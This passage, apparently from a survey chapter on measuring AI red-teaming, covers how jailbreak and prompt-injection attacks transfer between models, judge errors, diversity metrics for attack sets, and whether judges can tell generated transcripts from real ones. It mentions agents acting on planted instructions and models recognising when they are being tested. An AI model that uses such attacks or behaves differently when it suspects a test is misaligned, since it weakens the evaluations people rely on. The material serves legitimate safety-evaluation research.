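Suppose the shop is comparing bots A and B. An attacker model writes one set of scripts while practising on A and another while practising on B. The tester then runs both sets on both bots:

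| | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts tuned on A | 60% | 20% |
| Scripts tuned on B | 25% | 55% |

A tester using only the scripts tuned on A would conclude that A is three times as vulnerable as B, while a tester using only the scripts tuned on B would conclude that B is more than twice as vulnerable as A. Scripts made afresh for each bot succeed 60% of the time against A and 55% against B. Mixing the two tuned sets in equal parts gives 42.5% for A and 37.5% for B, which gets the comparison about right but understates what an attacker could achieve against either bot by practising on it.

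### Scripts kept after a lucky success

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a script can work on one run and fail on the next. If each script in a set works 30% of the time and the tester saves each one after a single success, the set's recorded success rate will be 100%, but only about 30% of the scripts will work on replay, even if the target has not changed.

If scripts differ in their probability of success $p$ and the tester keeps each one that succeeds on a single try, the expected success rate on replay is

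$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} .$$

Suppose these probabilities follow the beta distribution used earlier for goals, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 7.6$. The average script works 5% of the time, and those the tester keeps work $(a+1)/(a+b+1) = 1.4/9$, or about 16%, of the time. Keeping only scripts that succeed twice in a row would raise the success rate to 24%.

A search that continues until the judge accepts a prompt also selects on success. *REPRO* (2026) rewrites its prompt for each goal until the judge accepts one, and notes that its confidence intervals therefore do not describe the chance of success on a fixed budget.

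A tester has to replay attacks on the original target as well as on other models to separate luck from overfitting to the target. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the attacker's messages unchanged and ran each sequence three times on each model, sending every message to a fresh session. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on their original targets and in 11.8% on the other models. If the providers had not changed the models in the meantime, the drop from 100% to 67% comes from having selected attacks that succeeded, some of them by luck, and the further drop to 12% shows how closely the attacks fitted their targets.

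### Which attacks transfer

The results for each pair of models are very uneven:

| Attacks found on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

The 62 sequences, used as a fixed test, succeed 60.8% of the time on Gemini and 10.8% on Opus, so Gemini looks 5.6 times as vulnerable. In the live attacks, which adapted to each target, the rates were 16.8% and 7.9%, a ratio of 2.1. The fixed set exaggerates the difference because most of its sequences came from attacks on Gemini. Giving each source model equal weight reduces the ratio to 3.1.

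Excluding each target's own sequences raises the ratio to 15, but this comparison isn't necessarily fairer, because each model is then tested on a different set. Half of Gemini's set is sequences from GPT-5.4, which happen to work very well on Gemini. That result is also uncertain because there are only 12 sequences from GPT-5.4.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* ran a larger experiment with prompt injections rather than conversations, rerunning 2,679 successful contest attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. In the contest, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. In the rerun, they succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Nova 1 Premier, compared with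 45% against Gemini. The contest may overstate transfer, because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another.

Attacks that beat a strong model probably transfer well partly because of selection, since weak tricks that work on a weak model rarely work on a strong one. The Opus 4.6 sequences in Jain and colleagues' experiment are an exception, as they rarely worked on the other two models. Some of Opus's weaknesses were unusual, and an attack that relies on a weakness other models lack will not transfer to them. In one scenario, where the target had to protect a previous user's password, attackers succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts against Opus but in only one against each of the other models.

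Other studies report much higher transfer rates. *SEMA* (2026) trains an attacker to write a whole multi-turn script without seeing the target's replies. Scripts that had worked on a small open model succeeded 78% to 93% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4.1 mini. These scripts have less opportunity to fit one target's replies, but both new targets were fairly weak by 2026 standards.

The measured transfer rate can also depend on the success criterion. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversation templates that the judge had scored 5 on an open model, gpt-oss-120B, and replayed them unchanged on GPT-5. It reports that 28 of them (70%) scored at least 4 on GPT-5, but only 7 (17.5%) scored 5 again.

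### Attackers that practise on the target

Huang and colleagues compared fixed tests with attackers that had learned from the target. They divide methods into three families by how much contact the attacker has with the target:

- Methods that use only prior knowledge have no contact. A person or a model writes the test from a description of the unwanted behaviour, as in most published benchmarks.
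- Offline methods learn from exchanges that the attacker did not choose. The team sent messages from 140,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, to each target. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to work backwards from a reply to the message that had produced it. An ordinary attacker model that reads the target's earlier replies also counts as offline.
- Online methods send their own messages to the target and learn from the results by reinforcement learning.

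There were three tasks: making the target take back a correct answer, making it forget a preference the user had stated, and getting it to produce harmful content. Averaging the published results over the five main targets gives these success rates:

| Method | Takes back a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Produces harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test items | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
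| Untrained Qwen3-4B with instructions | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline training | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Online training, one attacker turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online training, two attacker turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Online training clearly did best on two of the tasks. Huang and colleagues report headline averages for it of 45%, 19% and 77%. These are slightly higher than any single row in the table because they use the better of the two online versions for each model, and a tester would not know in advance which version would do better. They also say in their summary that the fixed tests found few or no failures, which does not match the results on the small preference task.

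Training the attackers took a lot of data. For the first task, Huang and colleagues went through 73 items three times, with 32 candidate messages per item each time, or about 7,000 messages to each target. Offline training used 10 to 100 times as much data, but one offline attacker can serve many goals, so it might become competitive for a tester with more than a hundred goals. Letting the attacker write more turns did not help on average. Against a Mistral model, both the success rate and the efficiency fell as the number of attacker turns rose from one to three.

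The online attackers for this task also practised on the same 73 items that the team used to score them. They succeeded against Mistral 58% of the time with a single turn. Attackers trained on only one item each still averaged about 30% on the whole set, compared with 20.6% for the published scripts, so they had learned something about Mistral that applied to other items. The gap between 30% and 58% could come from more varied training or from having practised on the test items.

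The team ran each trained attacker against models from other families. The attacker trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best and the one trained on Mistral worst, although the Llama attacker had been the least successful on its own target and the Mistral attacker the most. Three attackers are too few to establish a rule, but *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) similarly found that training on stronger targets, or on several at once, improved transfer. Its attacker trained on a Qwen model succeeded 90.9% of the time on that model and 42.1% on others. In *MJ* (2026), by contrast, attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well on unseen models. Training on Llama 3.1 8B also gave the best transfer in the first experiment, so the choice of training target may matter as much as the method.

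### X-Teaming a year later

Old attacks often stop working on new models, but it is hard to tell how much safer the new models are. The contest attacks above succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Contestants had been able to practise only on the older model. The newer model may be more robust, or the attacks may be less suited to it, and only a new round of attacks could distinguish these explanations.

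A search method that generates new attacks for each target should become outdated more slowly than a fixed set of attacks. In one such method, X-Teaming, one model drafts varied plans for a conversation, another carries them out, and a third rewrites messages when the judge's score falls. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, reported success rates of 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 94.3% against GPT-4o, but only 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

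Qiao and colleagues reran X-Teaming in 2026 to compare it with EvoFlint, their evolutionary search. X-Teaming's average success rate was only 44.0%, with rates of 76.1% against Qwen3-32B, 62.3% against GPT-4o, 20.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.4% against GPT-5.4. They attribute the lower average to newer and more robust targets.

That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o appears in both studies and the rate against it fell by 32 points. The other three targets averaged 37.9% in the rerun, 24 points below GPT-4o. By this rough calculation, the changed setup explains more than half of the drop from 94.3% to 37.9%. Without Qwen3-32B, the remaining two targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 18.8%, so newer targets would explain 43 points of the drop and the setup 32. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o between the two studies, in which case the setup explains less.

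Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge, and the original study probably used 159 goals, as the rerun did, since its percentages all match fractions of 159. But the attacker changed from Qwen2.5-32B to a version of Gemma 3 that does not refuse. The budget may have differed too, since Qiao and colleagues used the default settings of the published code, while Rahman and colleagues allowed up to 50 plans and ten turns against the Claude models.

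X-Teaming's success rate is sensitive to its settings. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on a hardened Llama 3 model, raising the number of plans from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. Allowing one automatic rewrite of a failing message increased it from 70.7% to 92.7%. They chose the method's settings partly from these tests, so the settings may fit that Llama model better than others.

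The rerun is also incomplete. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, it covered only 94 of the 159 goals and succeeded on 19, so the success rate over all 159 could be anywhere from 12% to 53%. With four goals also missing for GPT-5.4, the average across the four targets could be anywhere from 42% to 53%. The rates have certainly dropped since 2025, but measuring how much of the drop is due to better models would require running the original setup unchanged on both old and new targets.

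### Judges that took no part in the search

If an attacker adapts to a judge's mistakes during the search and the same judge grades the final results, the success rate includes those mistakes. *AMT-X* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method, where one panel of judge models both guides the attacker and grades it.

Huang and colleagues used different judges for training and for the final score on two of their tasks, but both judges were Qwen3 models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. A manual check of 345 verdicts on harmful content found that 90% of the recorded successes were real. They also report a cruder measure that counts a success whenever the reply contains a given harmful sentence. Attackers scored between 86% and 99.5% on this measure, but some of the replies quoted the sentence only to condemn it.

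*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four open models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Some attacks seemed more successful than they were, especially best-of-N sampling, which can send up to 10,000 variations of one request and so gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. But people labelled only replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that judges usually get right, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate judges are over a whole test. It does show that recorded successes need to be checked.

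Two other checks found little sign that attackers had exploited a lenient judge. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Claude Haiku served as both attacker and judge, and GPT-5.4 then judged 178 of the transcripts. The two models agreed in 92.1% of cases on whether there was harm. GPT-5.4 rejected only 3 of the 92 cases that Haiku had recorded as at least partly harmful, and it found harm in 11 that Haiku had judged harmless. *REPRO* reports that replacing its judge with GPT-4 or a Mistral model would have raised its success rates.

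Results depend on both the judge and the attack. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, success rates fell most for Foot-In-The-Door and Chain of Attack, whose own judges were more permissive, and changed less for X-Teaming and Crescendo. Changing the judge can also change which model ranks first. *ProactBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to generate and judge ordinary, non-adversarial conversations, and GPT-5.5 ranked first overall. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 each judged a sample of 50 conversations, both put a Qwen model first. The models still divided broadly into the same stronger and weaker groups, so the choice of judge mattered most for models with similar scores.

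### A second attacker

Every attacker has preferred approaches, and a model that resists them may still fail against others. Rahman and colleagues' work on defences shows this clearly. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on conversations from X-Teaming or from ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn method, and then attacked each version with both:

| Training data | Success of ActorAttack | Success of X-Teaming |
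|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 21.4% | 79.2% |
| ActorAttack conversations | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| X-Teaming conversations | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Training a model on ActorAttack conversations cut its failures against ActorAttack by more than half but made it hardly any safer against X-Teaming. A developer who tested only with ActorAttack would not have seen this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so any improvement against those attacks may likewise not carry over to others.

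Several attackers find more failures than one. In Jain and colleagues' live tests, the best single attacker found 24 distinct successful inputs against Gemini, and three attackers together found 53, though part of the increase comes from having three times as many attempts. The choice of attacker also affected how the targets compared. Gemini failed 1.5 times as often as Opus when Opus was the attacker, and 3.4 times as often when Gemini was the attacker.

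### When to use a fixed set

A fixed set gives every model the same inputs, so one model cannot look worse just because the attacker had a lucky run against it. Other laboratories can repeat the test, and a developer can compare this year's model with last year's. Replaying a fixed set also takes fewer model calls. Jain and colleagues' replay took about 7 per trial, while a live attack took about 28, half of them to the attacker. Training an attacker for every new target, as Huang and colleagues did, takes thousands more.

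These advantages matter less if the set favours some of the models. For *AutoRed* (2025), Diao, Mou and colleagues ran several fixed sets of single prompts on eight models. Prompts from the CodeChameleon method succeeded 28% of the time on Qwen1.5-110B and 11% on GPT-4o, while prompts from another method, ReNeLLM, succeeded 28% and 75% of the time. Both models received the same prompts in each set, but GPT-4o appeared safer on the first set and Qwen1.5-110B on the second.

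Building the set from attacks on many models should reduce this problem. Diao and colleagues scored new prompts by how many of six small models they worked on, trained a verifier to predict that score, and kept the prompts it rated highest. The best group of prompts succeeded on 64% to 84% of attempts against seven of the eight larger models, and on 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four older sets written by people stayed below 10% on every model. Those prompts may have been easier for models to resist from the start, and developers may since have trained on them.

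Another option is to fix the attack procedure instead of the scripts. The same attacker then writes new messages for each target, with the same budget. This removes the advantage that fixed scripts give to a model they were not developed against, but it takes more computation, and the results still depend on which tactics the attacker tends to use. Tuning conversations until one target no longer detects that they are artificial carries a similar risk, since another target may still detect it.

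After the shoe shop's owner changes the bot's instructions, rerunning the saved refund conversations is a quick way to check that the old failures are gone. If they are, a new attacker should still try to get a refund, because the bot may now refuse refunds only in those conversations.

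## Measuring the diversity of a set of conversations

Suppose a new attacker gets the shoe shop's bot to grant 100 forbidden refunds. In 91 of these conversations, the customer says the shoes were a gift. The other nine customers each tell a different story. If the shop trains the bot to ignore gift stories, 91 of the 100 conversations will no longer produce a refund, but nine of the ten weaknesses will remain.

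Testers want diverse conversations partly because they reveal more kinds of failure. Most calculations with success rates also assume that the trials are independent, and diversity brings them closer to that. Testers learn little more from ninety-one versions of the gift story than from one.

### Counting types

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of types, which is ten here. This number ignores how common each type is, and it grows with sample size. A random half of these conversations would contain 5.5 types on average, so counts are comparable only between samples of the same size.

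The effective number of types takes frequency into account. If $p_i$ is the share of conversations of type $i$, it is the exponential of the Shannon entropy $H$:

$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Ten equally common types give an effective number of ten. Here $H = 0.91 \times 0.094 + 9 \times 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.50$, so the effective number is only about 1.65.

Neither figure covers types that the attacker has not found yet. For that, testers can borrow a method that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. If $K_1$ of the types in $n$ conversations occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next success is of a new type is

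$$\frac{K_1}{n} = \frac{9}{100} = 9\% .$$

This works because nine of the 100 conversations are each the only one of their type. If one of the 100 is removed at random, there is a 9% chance that its type is missing from the other 99. According to the exact identity in *Forking* (2026), the expected value of $K_1/n$ equals the expected chance of a new type after $n-1$ draws.

A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of conversations. (The curve for STING counted tasks instead.) Its expected height and slope are

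$$D(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right], \qquad D(n+1) - D(n) = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n ,$$

and the slope is the quantity that the Good–Turing method estimates. In the refund example, the curve is still rising by about one new type for every eleven successes.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only nine single cases, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 3% to 15%. It also depends heavily on the judge and on how the tester defines a type. If six of the nine odd stories were the judge's mistakes, the estimate would fall to 3 out of 94, or 3%. If the tester sorted the nine stories into three types of three, no type would occur only once and the estimate would be zero. The tester should therefore define the types before calculating the estimate.

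The 9% applies to this attacker's next success, not to the next refund to a real customer. It also assumes that the attacker keeps drawing from the same mix of conversations, which isn't true of an attacker that avoids what it has already tried.

### When to stop looking

A tester who recalculates the estimate after every conversation and stops at the first low figure will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it.

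The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets that new kinds of failure have become rarer than some threshold $u$. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(u - x),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the session contains a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $u = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a session with nothing new adds 10% to the money, while a new kind of failure wipes out 90% of it. As long as the true probability is 10% or more, the odds do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20. Reaching \$20 is therefore good evidence that the probability is now below 10%.

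A single game with these settings would need 32 sessions in a row without a new failure. Since nobody knows in advance when new failures will become rare, the method averages over games that start at different sessions and use different bet sizes.

Li, Hays and colleagues tested the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. At most 1,033 of these contained a failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 538 types, so the average type had fewer than two examples. In simulations that drew sessions from these records, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of an unseen kind of failure was below 10%. The chance of any failure was only about 21% to begin with. Halving the risk of a new kind of failure took thousands of sessions because rare failures made up so much of the total, though broader types would have shortened the test.

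The sessions were ordinary work, not attacks. The method can correct for a test that samples tasks in different proportions from real use, but only if the tester knows the real proportions, and testers rarely know them for serious misuse.

### Comparing words and meanings

Sorting conversations into types takes work, so many researchers measure differences in the text directly. One approach compares word sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of three-word sequences in two messages, their Jaccard distance is

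$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

"Can I return these shoes please" and "can I return these boots please" share two of their six distinct three-word sequences, so the distance between them is 0.67. "Would you take my trainers back" shares none with either, so it is at the maximum distance of 1 from both, although the customer wants the same thing. To match earlier work on automated testing, *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a related measure, Self-BLEU, as its main diversity score. Self-BLEU counts repeated single words. A paraphrase can increase the measured diversity on either score without exposing a new failure.

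Embeddings, the numerical representations behind EvoFlint's novelty score, handle paraphrases better. The usual measure is the mean distance over all pairs of texts,

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$. Word overlap can miss a change that this measure detects. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model and its target together, with 24 training iterations for the attacker. The mean embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell from 0.211 to 0.109. The three-word distance stayed near 0.95, because even similar attacks shared few exact sequences. In the last four iterations, between 83% and 88% of the attacks opened with the same four words.

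Diao and colleagues used mean embedding distance to compare sets of single prompts. CodeChameleon scored 0.29, ReNeLLM 0.67 and their own hardest set 0.83. They attribute their higher score to not using seed instructions. Instead, a model wrote each prompt from the viewpoint of a different invented person. Some of that distance may reflect only differences in vocabulary, since a pharmacist and a builder would phrase the same request differently. More than half of the personas behind their most successful prompts worked in health care, construction or manufacturing.

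A mean distance can also be the same for two tight clusters far apart as for an evenly scattered set. The Vendi score comes closer to counting types, but without requiring anyone to define them. It starts from a matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of texts, with ones on the diagonal. If $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \mu_i \ln \mu_i\right).$$

If conversations of the same type have similarity 1 and all others 0, the refund example scores 1.65, which equals its effective number of types. If the 91 gift stories are instead paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, the score doubles to 3.3, even though the bot has no more weaknesses.

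### How MultiBreak was built

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, set out to produce a large and varied set of multi-turn attacks. Its 10,389 fixed scripts have two to six user messages each. The researchers built it in a loop:

1. They pooled harmful goals from 14 existing datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 3,010 goals and 2,201 conversations to start from.
2. They trained three open models on the conversations to write new scripts.
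3. They ran each script on four target models and had judge models assess the replies. If at least 75% of the verdicts were successes and the script still matched its goal, they kept it.
4. If the verdicts were mixed, another model rewrote the script for a second try.
5. They added the successful scripts to the training data, crossed the achieved goals off the list and repeated the process.

Crossing off goals stops the writers from returning to the easiest ones. To measure the result, Song and colleagues sorted the conversations in MultiBreak and four earlier sets into 26 categories of harm and divided the entropy by its maximum, $D = H / \ln 26$. The effective number of categories is then $26^D$, which makes the scores easier to interpret:

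| Set | Conversations | Distinct goals | Diversity score | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedQueen | 56,000 | 656 | 0.680 | 9.2 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 1,078 | 0.762 | 12.0 |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 537 | 406 | 0.810 | 14.0 |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 961 | 0.843 | 15.6 |
| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2,665 | 0.942 | 21.5 |

RedQueen, the largest set, is the least diverse because it combines 1,400 goals with 40 templates. MultiBreak was likely to be the most diverse, since it drew on the other four sets and ten more datasets.

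The approaches in MultiBreak vary much less than its subjects. Song and colleagues also sorted the scripts into seven kinds of attack, and two of these make up 91% of the total. The effective number of kinds is about 2.7 out of seven, and the researchers' own formula would give a diversity score of 0.51. A developer could therefore use MultiBreak to see which subjects a model handles badly, but it is a much narrower test of how the model handles different ways of arguing.

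The loop also changed the mix of subjects. Medical, legal, financial and similar advice grew from 8% of the original goals to 25% of the final scripts, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute this to some subjects being easier to attack than others. Advice rose from seventh place to first and fraud fell from first to joint fifth, although they say that the order of the categories stayed the same. The effective number of categories, out of nine broad ones, fell from 8.0 to 7.4, a modest loss for a process that kept only successful scripts.

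Some of the variety may also consist of attacks wrongly counted as successful. When people checked replies from one small DeepSeek model, they found that Llama Guard, one of the judges in the loop, had flagged 60% of the harmless replies as harmful.

### Filling a grid

A tester can also list the combinations of harm and approach in advance and count how many the test cases cover. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that keep files and memories between tasks, using nine risks and twelve attack strategies, which give 108 combinations. It generates complete test cases, including the documents and web pages that the agent will see, rather than conversations.

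Without guidance, the generator mostly produced cases in the same few cells. The researchers gave it a running count of successful cases in each cell and a summary of patterns it had overused, with instructions to favour less-covered cells. They tested separately whether an attacker can plant a malicious instruction in the agent's files and whether the agent acts on one that is already there. After 500 samples, the successful cases covered more than 65 cells for planting and more than 95 for acting.

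The text calls these 500 successful attacks, but the graph plots coverage against generated samples. If they were generated samples, the success rates that the system had reached by 1,500 samples (20.1% and 46.1%) would imply about 100 and 230 successes. Scattering $n$ successes evenly at random over 108 cells fills an average of

$$108\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{108}\right)^{n}\right]$$

of them, which comes to about 66 and 95. The guided generator would then have done about as well as picking cells at random, which is still useful if an unguided one repeats itself. If all 500 were successes, random picking would have filled 107 cells and the generator was still favouring some of them.

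Coverage counts a cell with one case the same as a cell with twenty. The benchmark that Li, Hu and colleagues extracted has 330 cases in 100 cells, which leaves many combinations with only a few examples. A grid also has no cell for a risk its designers did not think of, while a discovery curve can keep rising as new types turn up.

### Whether success narrows the attacks

Tava measured how far training for success narrows an attacker's range in an earlier experiment, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which also trained an attacker and a target together. For each goal $b$, let $d_b(u)$ be the mean embedding distance between the attacks after $u$ updates. The share of the original diversity that remains is

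$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)} .$$

Over 24 updates, diversity fell by 37% to 39% in three separate runs, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Part of the loss comes from the attacks getting longer. They roughly doubled in length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

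In two runs, diversity rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level before it fell, so an early measurement would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Counting approaches by type also revealed a difference that embedding diversity did not. In one run, the largest family of approaches accounted for 79% of successes at the end, and in another only 32%, although both runs had lost 37% of their embedding diversity.

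The follow-up experiment suggests that diversity falls because rewarding success pulls the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks. In the three original runs, successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general after every one of the 72 updates. When Tava kept the target fixed, the attacker had lost half its diversity by the twelfth update, compared with 11% when the target kept training. By the twenty-fourth, the loss was about half in both conditions. A target that learns may delay the narrowing, but each condition had only one run, and runs varied widely in the early iterations.

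Both experiments used single prompts. For conversations, the evidence is that the attackers Huang and colleagues trained were repetitive and that MultiBreak's subjects shifted modestly. Neither finding measures how the loss of diversity grows as attacks become more successful.

Selecting for success does not always reduce diversity. Diao and colleagues' hardest prompts, those their verifier predicted would work on all six small models, had a mean distance of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the next-hardest group. The personas supplied the variety, and the filter only chose among finished prompts. Training can also reward an attacker model for diversity. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal used in training but raised it on others. With some settings, it made training collapse.

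### Measuring how a conversation unfolds

All these measures can miss what makes two conversations alike. Suppose one customer asks a chatbot for a refund on shoes and another asks, in Portuguese, for a refund on a handbag. Each is refused, gives a new reason, is refused again, then quotes the bot's apology and gets the refund. An embedding of the whole transcript will mostly reflect the products, the language and the bot's long replies, so the two embeddings may be far apart.

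A tester could instead label each step and compare the sequences of labels. The distance between two conversations would be the number of steps to add, remove or change to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The distance between these two customers' conversations is zero. The effective number, if calculated from the labels, would count distinct story arcs rather than distinct subjects.

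The tester can easily measure pacing by recording the turn when the customer first asks for the refund and the turn when the bot first gives in. To track changes of topic, the tester can measure how similar each message is to the one before it. Song and colleagues already calculate this to check that their scripts flow naturally, but they report only an average. The spread across conversations would show whether some customers stray from the topic more than others.

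Responses to refusal probably matter most, because an adaptive attacker reacts to a refusal and a fixed script does not. If customers respond to 80 of 100 refusals by giving a new reason, to ten by repeating themselves and to ten by changing the subject, the effective number of responses is 1.9. An attacker with a lower number handles refusal more predictably, no matter how much its wording varies.

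The tester should rely on such labels only after two people have applied them to the same conversations and largely agreed. The tester also needs to know whether different labels correspond to different failures. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a definition that would settle this, in which a failure is new if the fixes already in place would not prevent it. If teaching the bot to resist the shoe customer also stops the handbag customer, the two conversations exposed the same weakness.

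## Tests of whether a judge can tell generated conversations from real ones

A varied set of refund conversations may still contain nothing that a real customer would write. To check, the shoe shop's tester could show a judge one generated conversation and one real one and ask which is real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, built a score on comparisons of this kind, called the realism win rate. A language model acts as the judge and compares a generated transcript $g$ with each of $N$ real transcripts $r_1, \dots, r_N$. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which $g$ passes for the real one:

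$$w(g) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge picks } g \text{ over } r_i\right] .$$

An error rate of 0% means the judge always spots the generated transcript, and 50% means it can't tell the generated transcript from the real one. If the rate is far above 50%, the judge can tell them apart but labels them the wrong way round, so *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, reports the distance from 50% in either direction.

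### Win rates, ratings and awareness

A judge can also read one transcript alone and rate its realism, say from 0 to 10. Such absolute scores are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well calibrated the judge is. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate real coding sessions, it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so small improvements that showed in the win rate often didn't show in the ratings.

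Evaluation awareness is a property of the target model, whereas a win rate can come from any judge. Researchers usually measure awareness by searching the target's replies, and its written reasoning before them, for remarks that the conversation may be a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not write down. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat such remarks as a lower bound on awareness. They also have the target judge transcripts, and consider the resulting win rate closer to an upper bound because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think of it unprompted.

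Models can rank differently on how often they mention a possible test and how well they tell tests from real use when asked. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, but was slightly better at telling the two apart when asked. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that it had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

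### Realistic openings in unrealistic conversations

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make a simulated user more convincing by improving its messages one at a time. The researchers used base models, which continue text but have not been trained to act as assistants. They took opening messages from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot logs, and had another model briefly describe each one. They then trained two base models to turn a description back into a message, and gave a third, Llama 3.1 405B, many examples in its prompt.

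A Claude Opus 4.5 judge found the generators' messages much harder to tell from real ones than messages written by Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary assistant model. The generators did worse on coding requests, which differ from the chats in WildChat.

Next, the researchers gave the Llama generator to a Petri auditor, which could describe a message, receive several versions and send one to the target. They ran ten conversations of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with the user. For comparison, they chose 25 real WildChat conversations whose users were in unusual or vulnerable situations. The generator raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of the whole conversation did not improve.

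A longer text gives the judge more clues, which could explain part of this result. In a standard model of perception, if each message alone has a win rate of $w_1$ and provides independent evidence, $n$ messages together have a win rate of

$$w_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(w_1)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thirty messages that each had a win rate of 47% would together have one of only 34%. In practice the clues repeat, so the decline should be smaller. For one simple simulator in *SWE-WhatIf*, the judge's accuracy was 42.2 points away from chance on single replies and 44.4 points away on whole sessions.

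In its written reasons, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour less often with the generator, in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But it still often cited stories that developed too neatly and harmful subjects that looked like tests. The refund customer, for example, makes one argument per message, each a little stronger than the last, until the bot gives in. A real customer might lose the order number, ask about something else and come back an hour later. The judge's stated reasons may not be what decided its verdicts, but they fit the finding that better wording alone did not help.

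Simulators trained on whole conversations have done better, at least with ordinary requests. In *TRACER* (2026), people compared pairs of dialogues, one with a real user and one with a simulated user who had the same profile. Over 500 sampled sessions, they identified the real user more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model simulated the other. These models wrote too neatly and made almost no human slips. When TRACER's own trained simulator was used instead, people were right 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

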